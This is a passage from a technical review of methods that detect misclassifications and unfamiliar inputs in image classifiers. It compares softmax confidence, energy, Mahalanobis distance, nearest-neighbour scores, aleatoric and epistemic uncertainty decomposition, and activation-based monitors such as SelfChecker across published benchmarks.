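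An operator with a fixed requirement, such as 95% accuracy, may not need the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, has better accuracy and AURC on ImageNet than ViT-B/32-SAM, a Vision Transformer. But Galil and colleagues found that EfficientNet-V2-XL could not reach 95% accuracy at any coverage, because too many of its most confident answers were wrong. The Vision Transformer exceeded 95% whenever it answered fewer than half of the images.

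### The main scores

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, the network's confidence in its answer. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) established it as the baseline for later work. The score was a poor estimate of the probability that an answer was right, since confidence in wrong answers averaged 86% on MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits), 80% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on CIFAR-100. But it was good at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.97, 0.93 and 0.87 on the same datasets. For a small text network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, the AUROC was 0.82.

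Researchers have since proposed many alternatives, which use more information or more computation:

- Entropy, −Σ p_i log p_i, takes in the probabilities of all the classes. Probabilities of 0.67, 0.33 and 0 have an entropy of 0.63, while 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 have 0.83, so entropy treats the second answer as less certain even though the confidence is equal. With only two classes, entropy and confidence always give the same ranking.
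- The trust score works with distances between activations in the layer before the last. It divides the distance from the input to the nearest training example of any other class by the distance to the nearest training example of the predicted class. A score of 3 means that the input lies three times closer to the predicted class.
- Learned confidence comes from a second, smaller network. The best-known version, ConfidNet, reads the main network's activations and estimates the probability that the main network gave to the correct class. It needs errors to learn from, and a network that classifies almost all its training examples correctly supplies very few.
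- Dropout sampling, or Monte Carlo dropout, uses a training trick that sets randomly chosen activations to zero. Leaving the trick switched on in use makes the output vary from run to run. The program runs each input perhaps 10 to 50 times and averages the probabilities.
- An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks that developers trained separately from different random starting weights.

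Dropout sampling multiplies the running time, and an ensemble multiplies the training time as well. Both can change the network's answers, which makes it harder to compare their scores fairly with softmax scores.

### Do the advanced scores beat softmax?

In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) took particular care to make the comparison fair. They tested nine scores, including all of those above except entropy used on its own, on six kinds of medical image: colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT, breast ultrasound, chest X-rays and retinas. Where possible, they applied different scores to the same trained network, and they trained every network with dropout so that the dropout method would have no training advantage. They repeated the training five times and measured AUROC, along with the share of errors that a system misses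 when it wrongly flags 20% of right answers.

No score consistently beat softmax. AUROCs were above 0.75 on all six datasets, so the scores could detect errors, but on most datasets they still missed a large share at that false-alarm rate. The trust score did well on some datasets but significantly worse than softmax on the kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the network's activations separated the classes less cleanly. Ensembles raised accuracy, for example from 83.8% to 85.3% on colon tissue, but didn't consistently improve detection of the remaining errors. A hospital might still prefer an ensemble because it makes fewer errors.

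Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, reached a similar result under a much wider range of conditions. They tested small convolutional networks and Vision Transformers on six datasets, including wildlife photographs and tumour tissue, and then on blurred or noisy images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, and entirely new classes. They used AURC, which some of the same researchers later criticised when they introduced AUGRC. Softmax was best or close to best everywhere except on the new classes. ConfidNet, which was designed and first tested on simpler images, did worse than plain softmax on the wildlife photographs, with an AURC of 0.143 against 0.062.

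That summary slightly overstates how well softmax performs. Jaeger and colleagues also count softmax averaged over 50 dropout runs as a softmax baseline, and it often did better than the plain version. On familiar tumour tissue, plain softmax had an AURC of 0.010, while a method that teaches the network to abstain during training did better, at 0.004. No alternative beats softmax reliably across datasets, but one may still do better on a particular task.

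The choice of measure can also determine whether an alternative method appears better. ConfidNet's original paper reported that it beat dropout sampling on AUROC for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Jaeger and colleagues reproduced this result. But dropout sampling also made the network more accurate, and it scored better on AURC, where lower is better (0.067 against 0.073 on CIFAR-100).

Some published improvements over softmax may come from rounding error. Computers usually store softmax confidences with 32 bits, and at that precision many very high confidences round to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. For a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues found that this rounding lowered softmax's AUROC from 0.949 to 0.859. They recommend using 64 bits or applying temperature scaling before softmax.

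However, *What classifiers know what they don't?* (Belghazi and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared eight training methods on ImageNet-sized data and found that the two best for judging uncertainty were ensembles and MIMO, a single network that behaves like several. The tests covered both known and new classes, so the result is broader than failure prediction on familiar data. Galil and colleagues found that dropout sampling, with 30 runs per image and entropy as the score, consistently lowered AUROC compared with plain softmax on the same networks.

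The choice of network can affect failure prediction more than the choice of confidence score. Galil and colleagues applied softmax confidence to 523 ImageNet classifiers and found AUROCs from 0.77 to 0.88. The best were a group of Vision Transformers, one of which could answer on 47% of the images and be right on 99% of those. Networks trained to imitate another network's outputs (distillation) also tended to separate their errors from their correct answers better than otherwise identical networks.

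Harikumar and Rana's *TRUST* (2025) offers a more recent alternative. It nudges an input until the network's confidence in its original answer is close to 100%, then measures how much the direction of the activations has changed. A small change suggests that the input was already close to a cluster of training examples. The paper reports better AURCs than those of conventional scores on datasets including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

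However, their CIFAR-10 comparison is weak evidence against softmax. The rival methods use networks whose accuracies range from 86.6% to 94.4%, and AURC improves with accuracy. One rival, SIRC, builds on softmax confidence. Accuracy was 91.3% on the 20% of images it scored highest and 92.1% on all the images, so choosing images at random would have done better. Softmax usually does much better than this, so I would suspect the set-up of the baselines before concluding that softmax had failed.

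So softmax still seems to be the best score for detecting errors on familiar kinds of input. But the broad comparisons behind that judgement date from 2022 and 2023 and do not cover scores proposed since.

### When calibration makes errors harder to find

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, found that better calibration often makes failure prediction worse, even though overconfidence in wrong answers is a problem for both tasks. They trained four network designs on CIFAR-10 with five techniques that improve calibration. Average AUROC fell in all 20 combinations, although in some the drop was negligible.

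Label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct class, worsened failure prediction the most. On ResNet-110 it lowered the AUROC from 0.908 to 0.819. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, lowered it to 0.869. According to Zhu and colleagues, such methods make average confidence match accuracy more closely but leave the confidences of right and wrong answers less well separated. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports that many methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs also worsen failure prediction and make networks underconfident in their right answers.

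The result depends partly on the measure. When the threshold is set to keep 95% of the right answers, a slightly smaller share of errors passes with the mixup networks than with the ordinary ones in all four designs, for example 41% instead of 45% on ResNet-110. Their lower AUROC must come from other thresholds. Calibration and failure prediction can also improve together, as Zhu and colleagues found with training methods designed to find "flat" solutions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss.

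Studies disagree about whether temperature scaling improves failure prediction. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that it cannot have any effect because it only rescales confidence. That is true with two classes, but with more, changing the temperature can change how inputs rank by confidence. Zhu and colleagues found that temperature scaling did not help, while Galil and colleagues found that it usually raised AUROC. Whether the temperature was above or below 1 may explain the difference. In Galil and colleagues' study, AUROC tended to rise for networks that received a temperature below 1 and fall for those that received one above 1. Zhu and colleagues set out to treat overconfidence, which requires a temperature above 1.

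Across all 523 classifiers, AUROC and ECE had a rank correlation of −0.44. Since a low ECE is good, networks that did well on one measure had a moderate tendency to do well on the other. The correlation varied widely between families. It was −0.74 among 33 ResNets but +0.76 among 28 XCiT transformers, where the networks that separated their errors best were usually the worst calibrated. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence of good failure prediction unless one knows how the two are related in that family.

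### Supervisors in software systems

Software engineers study the same problem but call it supervision. A supervisor is a monitor whose alarm triggers a safe response, such as stopping a car at the roadside. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, argue that the network's errors matter only while the supervisor lets the system continue. They therefore use the harmonic mean of the accuracy on accepted inputs and the share of inputs accepted, which they call the S1 score.

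They trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and set each supervisor's threshold to give false alarms on about 1%, 5% or 10% of the right answers in validation data. All the supervisors raised accuracy, but sometimes they rejected a large share of the inputs. On corrupted digits, plain softmax at the 10% setting raised accuracy from 76% to 96% but accepted only 49% of the images.

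No supervisor was best everywhere. Weiss and Tonella ranked 15 combinations of network type and score by S1. An ensemble of 50 networks, scored by how many members disagreed with the overall answer, had the best average rank, 2.8. Plain softmax averaged 6.2, and the dropout methods between 6.1 and 7.3. Ensembles with other scores averaged between 6.1 and 7.6, so they did not clearly improve on softmax.

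The winning supervisor's lead is probably partly due to its threshold. A count of disagreeing members takes few distinct values, so the threshold cannot always match the intended false-alarm rate. On ordinary digits at the 10% setting, the winning supervisor accepted 95% of the images with 98% accuracy, while the same kind of ensemble scored by average softmax accepted 88% with nearly perfect accuracy. The winner's more lenient result has the higher S1 score, 0.97 to 0.93, but an operator who cared mainly about errors would choose the softmax version.

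Some inputs have no single right answer, such as a handwritten mark that could be a 1 or a 4. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) built a generator that makes such images by blending features of two classes. They then tested 16 supervisors on four kinds of difficult input: ambiguous images, adversarial ones (altered slightly to fool a network), corrupted ones, and invalid ones, such as a picture of a shoe given to a digit classifier. The table gives AUROCs for telling each kind from ordinary digits.

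| Supervisor | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble, average softmax | 0.97 | not tested | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Distance from training activations (MDSA) | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

MDSA measures how far an input's activations lie from those of training examples in the predicted class. An autoencoder is a separate network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, and a poor copy suggests that the input is unlike the training data. Neither method detects ambiguous inputs well. Weiss and colleagues had included ambiguous images in the training data, so an image halfway between a 1 and a 4 resembled training examples, and MDSA even rated such images as more normal than ordinary digits. The autoencoder's near-perfect result on invalid inputs also depended on the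 datasets used. When it was trained on clothing images and had to reject digits, its AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance.

An operator who expects all four kinds of trouble would need more than one supervisor. Unlike the earlier AUROCs, these are scored against the kind of input rather than whether the network was wrong. An alarm on a blurred 7 counts as a success even if the network reads the 7 correctly, so a supervisor can score well here and still withhold many right answers.

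## Unfamiliar inputs and the two kinds of uncertainty

A network trained to sort photographs into cats and dogs will also label a photograph of an aeroplane as one or the other, possibly with high confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors are designed to identify inputs that differ in kind from the training data. They give each input a score and flag those above a threshold. To test a detector, researchers mix the network's ordinary test images with images from another collection and use AUROC to measure how well the scores separate the two groups.

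An input can be unfamiliar in two ways. Under semantic shift, it belongs to a class the network has no label for, like the aeroplane. Under covariate shift, the class is known but the picture looks different because of fog, blur or a new scanner. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most research on out-of-distribution detection deals only with semantic shift.

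### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

OOD detection and failure prediction have different targets, as four answers from a cat-and-dog network show.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | Clear photo of a dog, answer "dog": no alarm from either method | Ordinary photo of a dog, answer "cat": only failure prediction should raise an alarm |
| **Unfamiliar input** | Sketch of a dog, answer "dog": only OOD detection should raise an alarm | Photo of an aeroplane, answer "dog": both should raise an alarm |

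Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety monitor should catch errors and that unfamiliarity is only a proxy for them. They knew where each image came from, so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and measure how many errors it would catch. They tested it on 27 unfamiliar image sets with two network designs. When the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests. It missed a larger share when the images were corrupted or altered by an attack.

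The share of errors that OOD detection can catch also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a network gets 5% of familiar images wrong and receives 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 from new classes. It makes 500 errors on the familiar images and 10,000 on the others, so a perfect OOD detector catches 95% of its errors. If the network instead receives 10,000 familiar images and only 100 from new classes, it makes 600 errors and the same detector catches 17% of them.

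### Should a monitor flag a correctly classified sketch?

Researchers disagree about whether a monitor should flag the sketch of a dog that the network labels correctly. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark covering about 40 detection methods, say it should not. A person sorting dogs from cars would not call an oddly rendered dog something new. And if a flag stops the network from answering, flagging the sketch wastes the network's ability to generalise. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) takes the same view.

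Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, defend flagging, at least in medicine. An unexpected mark on a scan can hide the evidence needed for a diagnosis. If the network still gives the right label, it is right by coincidence, and nobody should rely on its answer. A third option, which *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) attributes to Averly and Chao, is to use the network's own results to determine which shifted inputs count as OOD.

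I think the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Anthony and colleagues have in mind images on which accuracy falls sharply, while Zhang and colleagues have in mind images that people recognise easily. The network may have labelled the dog correctly by luck, which we can check by measuring its accuracy on many similar sketches. Guérin and colleagues mention a definition based on this kind of measurement, in which a set of images is OOD if the network's accuracy on it falls below a level chosen by the user. Their CIFAR-10 network was right on 94% of the original test images, 80% after they doubled the brightness and 55% after they tripled it. A user who needs 75% accuracy would accept the images with doubled brightness and flag those with tripled brightness. However, this definition requires labelled examples of each kind of shift, and it applies to kinds of input instead of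 single inputs.

Existing detectors do not do what Zhang and colleagues want. When the team counted corrupted and restyled pictures of known classes as familiar, most detectors' AUROC on the harder ImageNet tests fell by more than 10 points. The AUROC of maximum softmax probability, the baseline score from failure prediction, fell from 0.76 to 0.61. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) set the thresholds of seven detectors so that each rejected 75% of the images from new classes. At those thresholds, all seven rejected correctly classified images much more often if the images had undergone a covariate shift.

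### Energy, Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours

Three scores represent the main approaches. I write each so that a higher value means a less familiar input. The energy score uses the logits z:

energy(x) = −log Σ_i exp(z_i)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give an energy of −2.4, and logits of 12, 11 and 10 give −12.4. Softmax gives both sets a confidence of 0.67, so energy reflects the overall level of the logits and softmax does not. The energy score relies on familiar inputs producing larger logits than unfamiliar ones. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, because its loss depends only on the softmax output, which stays the same when every logit rises by the same amount.

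Mahalanobis distance uses h(x), the activations in the layer before the last:

distance(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average of h over the training examples of class c, and the matrix Σ describes how much the activations vary around those averages and which of them vary together. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ makes a departure count for less in directions where the training data vary a lot. For example, a step of length 2 adds 1 to the score in a direction with variance 4, but 16 in an independent direction with variance 0.25. The formula assumes that every class forms a Gaussian cloud of the same shape, and that unfamiliar inputs depart from the clouds in directions where familiar inputs hardly vary.

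The nearest-neighbour score drops the assumption about shape. It scales the activations to length one, u(x) = h(x)/‖h(x)‖, and measures the distance to the k-th closest training example x_(k):

distance_k(x) = ‖u(x) − u(x_(k))‖

It still assumes that unfamiliar inputs lie far from the training examples. The system also has to store those examples' activations, which takes memory and, as Zhang and colleagues point out, makes it vulnerable to privacy attacks.

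### Does the ranking of detectors hold?

Zhang and colleagues found that no detector performed best in every test. The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. "Near" sets are meant to be harder to tell from the training data than "far" sets.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
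| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

Nearest neighbours did best of the four on CIFAR-10 and on the far ImageNet sets but fell behind softmax and energy on the near ImageNet sets. ASH, which removes and rescales activations before computing a score, changed rank more. On ImageNet it beat all four, with AUROCs of 0.78 on near sets and 0.96 on far sets, but on CIFAR-10 it was worse than all four, with 0.75 and 0.78. Zhang and colleagues labelled sets "near" or "far" by their content for CIFAR-10 but by how well detectors did for ImageNet, so the lower scores on near ImageNet sets are partly a result of the grouping.

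The way a network is trained also affects how well detectors work on it. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet, that differed only in training method. The tests used eight sets of unfamiliar images. The kind of unfamiliar image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of network and detector explained another 21%, far more than either the network or the detector did alone. Several detectors, including ASH, did best or nearly best on the ResNet-50 with the original, standard training, the network researchers usually develop detectors on.

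Accuracy did not consistently predict detection either. Among networks less accurate than the standard one, higher accuracy went with better detection (a rank correlation of 0.38), but among more accurate networks the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08).

GRAM's results differ sharply between the two benchmarks. This detector compares statistics of the activations in many layers with those seen in training. It came fourth from last among the 19 add-on scores that Zhang and colleagues ran on ImageNet, but Krumpl and colleagues rank it among the most consistent detectors. Krumpl and colleagues also test on handwritten digits, clothing pictures and synthetic images, which may suit GRAM. The difference could also come from how each group set up the method.

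Krumpl and colleagues also tested whether the same scores could find the networks' errors on familiar images. Their figures, averaged over the 56 networks, fill in most of the two-by-two table above:

| Score | Right from wrong answers, familiar images only | Familiar images answered correctly from unfamiliar ones | Familiar images answered wrongly from unfamiliar ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
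| Nearest neighbours | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Softmax often fails to distinguish difficult familiar images from unfamiliar ones. GRAM distinguishes them but detects errors no better than chance. An operator who chose a monitor only by its out-of-distribution detection score could easily pick one that misses ordinary mistakes.

Which detector performs better can depend on the colour of an unfamiliar mark in the image. Anthony and colleagues tested 40 methods, in one case on a network that classifies skin lesions and had never seen ink marks in training. For VGG16, an older convolutional design, Mahalanobis distance detected red ink, which resembles the lesions, with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.60 for softmax. For green, purple and black ink the order reversed, with 0.52 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.60 for softmax. They attribute this to colour changes moving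 the activations in directions where the training data already vary a lot, which Mahalanobis distance gives less weight. However, the red-ink figure comes from only 22 images. On hundreds of images containing printed colour charts, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.74 for both groups of colours.

### Do the detectors measure the right thing?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no adjustment to these scores will fix them. Scores based on activations measure whether the network represents an input in an unusual way, while scores based on logits measure whether its choice among its classes is uncertain. Neither measures whether the input came from a different source, and a network trained only on familiar classes need not learn the features that would reveal this.

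A network trained on CIFAR-10's aeroplanes, cats and trucks was tested on dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so their activations overlapped, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.54. Logits fail in two other ways. First, some ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the network gives uncertain predictions even though the photographs are familiar. Logit scores separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Second, networks give confident answers to some unfamiliar inputs. Across 14 networks, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

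Li and colleagues then tried to estimate how much of this error no detector could avoid. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which gave it information that a real detector never has. It still could not completely separate the harder unfamiliar sets from the familiar images. They also restricted Mahalanobis distance to the directions that worked best for a given unfamiliar set. Its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average, but the directions that helped with one set made detection worse on others.

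There is a mathematical reason for this. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that the best possible OOD score is a ratio:

p_unfamiliar(x) / p_familiar(x)

A detector can estimate the ratio's denominator from training data, but the numerator depends on which unfamiliar inputs it will encounter. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar data is centred on 0 and unfamiliar data on 2, both with a variance of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data rates readings of −2 and 2 as equally unusual. But the unfamiliar source is about seven times more likely than the familiar one to produce a reading of 2, and about 400 times less likely to produce a reading of −2. The best score therefore differs between unfamiliar datasets, which explains why no detector performs best on every benchmark.

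Detectors can still be useful, even though this argument shows that they come without a guarantee. AUROCs above 0.9 on many far sets are good enough for some purposes, and Li and colleagues report that pre-training on large and varied data generally helps. Their estimate of unavoidable error is also uncertain, because a non-linear classifier might separate activations that a linear one cannot, and detectors such as GRAM also use earlier layers.

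*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) supports Li and colleagues but also identifies a more ordinary cause of poor results. In one widely used benchmark of near sets, the supposedly unfamiliar images included a class the network had been trained on. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.33 to 0.91, so some of the failures in this literature may come from errors in the tests.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

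A popular way to distinguish hard inputs from unfamiliar ones is to split uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, as with the handwritten mark that could be a 1 or a 4, and would remain however much the network learned. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the network has not learned, and it is the only part that more labeled training data could remove. Many researchers expect epistemic uncertainty to be high on unfamiliar inputs, so they use it for OOD detection.

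The standard way to separate the parts needs several sets of probabilities for each input, for example from an ensemble of M networks. If p_m is the output of network m, p̄ is the average output and H is entropy, then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + I

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual networks is the aleatoric part. The remainder I, called mutual information, measures how much the networks disagree and is the epistemic part. Here is what the formula gives for two networks that judge whether a mark is a 1 or a 4:

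| Probability of "1" from each network | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The average output is the same in every row, so a user who saw only the average could not tell an ambiguous mark from one that the networks had not learned to read. The interpretation assumes that the networks disagree about marks they have not learned to read. If they all learned the same mistake from the same data, they agree, and the epistemic part is zero even though better data would correct the mistake.

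Li and colleagues object to using epistemic uncertainty for OOD detection at all. As a network is trained on more images of cats and dogs, its epistemic uncertainty about how to separate them shrinks towards zero, but it can still be given an image of an aeroplane. In their experiment with a network that modelled uncertainty about the weights of its last layer, adding training data from the familiar classes made OOD detection worse.

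### Nineteen methods on one network

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated in practice. They reimplemented 19 methods, including ensembles, dropout sampling, temperature scaling and Mahalanobis distance, and evaluated them on 13 tasks. They ran only 18 of the methods on ImageNet because one was too unstable. All the ImageNet tests started from the same pre-trained ResNet-50, so differences in network design could not explain the results. Many methods produce a range of probabilities for each input, and there are up to 14 formulas for turning that range into a single score. They used whichever formula worked best, so a poor result is unlikely to come from a bad choice of formula.

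Twelve of the methods produce the range of probabilities that the entropy formula needs. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between their aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12. Images with a high estimate for one kind of uncertainty nearly always had a high estimate for the other, so the second estimate added little information. A different decomposition formula gave similar results.

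Some correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates is unavoidable, because ImageNet has fewer ambiguous images than clear ones. A network trains on fewer of them, so both kinds of uncertainty should be higher for them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this effect by comparing the methods' epistemic estimates with disagreement among human annotators, a proxy for true aleatoric uncertainty. That correlation was at most 0.45, and they conclude that the formulas cause the rest of the correlation between the two estimates.

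The entropy formula is another reason to expect the two kinds of uncertainty to correlate. They add up to the total and neither can be negative, so both must be close to zero whenever the total is. A test set with many easy images therefore raises the correlation. This supports attributing the correlation to the formula, but I would not treat 0.45 as a firm upper limit on the correlation that the data alone can cause, because the annotators' disagreement and the epistemic estimates are both noisy, and noise usually lowers the measured correlation.

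On the separate tasks, different methods came out ahead:

- **OOD detection.** The unfamiliar images were ImageNet pictures with moderate corruptions, which had lowered accuracy by 27%. Mahalanobis distance did best, but it was the only method tuned on corruptions of exactly that severity. Its advantage disappeared one level higher.
- **Aleatoric uncertainty.** Almost all methods had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 with the annotators' disagreement. Mahalanobis distance had practically none.
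- **Failure prediction.** Most methods were within 0.014 of the ordinary network's AUROC. Mahalanobis distance could not tell right answers from wrong ones. Two "evidential" methods, which train the network to output a distribution over possible probabilities, did clearly better, but their networks were less accurate.
- **Calibration.** Temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation, which estimates a range of plausible weights around the trained ones, improved greatly on the ordinary network, although they were no better than it at failure prediction.

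Zhang and colleagues found Mahalanobis distance the weakest of the four scores in the earlier table, which does not necessarily contradict the OOD result because the two studies define "unfamiliar" differently. Zhang and colleagues used unfamiliar images from new classes, and they want a detector to accept the corrupted pictures that Mucsányi and colleagues wanted it to flag. The same detector can rank first or last depending on which definition the tester adopts.

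Results on small images also carried over poorly to large ones. For nine of the 13 tasks, the rankings of methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of 0.5 or less. As corruptions grew more severe, most methods still ranked errors well on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 they did this less well as accuracy fell. The CIFAR-10 tests used a different network design, a Wide ResNet, so the dataset may not be the only cause of these differences.

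Mucsányi and colleagues suggest estimating the two kinds of uncertainty with separate methods instead of deriving both from one. Mahalanobis distance and the ordinary network's own uncertainty had a correlation of only 0.15. This is encouraging, but a low correlation does not show that either estimate measures the intended kind of uncertainty. The evidence that Mahalanobis distance captures epistemic uncertainty is its success on corruptions for which it was tuned.

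### Later studies

*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) found the same pattern outside photography. Its estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty were usually highly correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for one method.

Paplhám and colleagues argue that such correlations don't prove the estimates are poor. If a network errs mostly on ambiguous images, the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties rise and fall together, so good estimates of them should too. They propose measuring epistemic uncertainty as regret, the network's expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor. Suppose 60% of annotators call an image a cat and 40% call it a dog. The best possible answer, "cat", is wrong 40% of the time. A network that answers "dog" is wrong 60% of the time, so its regret is 20 percentage points. Measuring regret requires datasets in which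 many people labelled each image.

They ranked 14 methods on such data by how well each method's epistemic estimates identified regret, then ranked them again by OOD detection and by active learning, in which a program chooses the next images for people to label. On a version of CIFAR-10 with many labels per image, the regret ranking was largely unlike the other two, although each ranking was stable when they retrained the networks. Some pairs of methods swapped top and bottom places. This makes OOD detection a doubtful test of epistemic uncertainty in this sense and weakens the case for Mahalanobis distance as an epistemic measure.

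Their theory offers some comfort to users who only want to abstain. Let A be the true aleatoric uncertainty of an input and E its regret. The best score for deciding which answers to withhold, when the user limits both the error rate and the regret, has the form

(1 − λ)A + λE, with λ between ½ and 1

Ordinary abstention, which limits only the error rate, corresponds to λ = ½. At this value, the score ranks inputs by the sum of A and E, so failing to separate them does no harm. Separating them matters to users who care specifically about avoidable errors.

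*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) reports much more stable rankings than Mucsányi and colleagues found. It compared methods under controlled conditions with known noise and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical. As the conditions varied, W was at least 0.81 for epistemic estimates and 0.93 for aleatoric estimates. The two findings are compatible because this study kept the definition of each uncertainty fixed, while Mucsányi and colleagues compared rankings across different image collections and network designs. Even so, methods tended to rank higher when the process that generated the ground truth resembled their assumptions, and tree-based methods gained about four places.

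*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) claims to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty by estimating them from different sources, much as Mucsányi and colleagues had recommended. The epistemic estimate comes from disagreement within an ensemble, and the network learns the aleatoric estimate separately. Epistemic estimates tended to be higher for wrong predictions, while aleatoric estimates were nearly the same for right and wrong ones. However, the aleatoric estimate tracked human disagreement only on datasets whose labels recorded it.

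## Monitors that read a network's internal activations

Mahalanobis distance and the nearest-neighbour score use a network's activations to find unfamiliar inputs, while other monitors use them to find wrong answers. An image network computes thousands of activations between the pixels and the softmax output, and some of them may show signs of an error that are missing from the final confidence.

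SelfChecker compares the inner layers with the final answer, DeepInfer works backwards from the output to conditions on the input, and Prophecy learns rules that separate right answers from wrong ones. Pinconschi and colleagues ran all three monitors on the same 30 networks and found that DeepInfer did best on average. However, their tables appear to contain a scoring error and do not support the published ranking.

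### SelfChecker

Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, built SelfChecker on an earlier finding that a network sometimes reaches the right class in an inner layer and then changes it to a wrong one. The monitor works as follows:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record the activations of each layer, grouped by the examples' true class. To keep the data small, SelfChecker averages the output of each convolutional filter and drops neurons whose values hardly vary.
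2. For every combination of layer and class, fit a density, which is a function that is high where the training activations of that class are common and low where they are rare.
3. Run the validation examples through the network. In each layer, find the class with the highest density, called the layer's inferred class.
4. Search for the combinations of layers whose inferred classes would have given the best alarms on the validation examples. SelfChecker does this separately for each class, because some layers are informative about one class and misleading about another.
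5. In deployment, raise an alarm if most of the selected layers infer a class other than the network's answer.

The density in step 2 is a kernel density estimate, which places a small bell curve on every training example and averages the curves. For a single neuron with training values x_1 to x_m,

density(x) = (1 / mh) Σ_i K((x − x_i) / h)

where K is the standard bell curve and h sets its width. Suppose a neuron had values of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 on three training examples of class A, and 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4 on three of class B. With h = 0.5, a new value of 2.0 has a density of 0.24 under A and 0.06 under B, so the inferred class is A.

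Xiao and colleagues illustrate the vote with a small network that misclassified a handwritten 6 as a 1. Its three convolutional layers inferred 1, 6 and 6, so two of the three disagreed with its output. SelfChecker can also suggest a replacement class, in this case the correct one. For a 3 that the network classified correctly, the layers inferred 3, 3 and 2, which would not trigger an alarm.

The method assumes that deployment data resemble the training and validation data, and that an answer is more likely to be wrong when the classes inferred from the inner layers differ from it. In step 3, some class always has the highest density, even if the input is unlike anything in the training data and all the densities are tiny. The method could therefore infer "dog" from every layer of a cat-and-dog network given a picture of an aeroplane, and raise no alarm.

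On four image datasets and three network architectures, SelfChecker raised alarms on 60.56% of wrong predictions and 2.04% of correct ones. Its F1 score was 68%, higher than those of the three other monitors in the comparison, and ConfidNet had the second-highest score.

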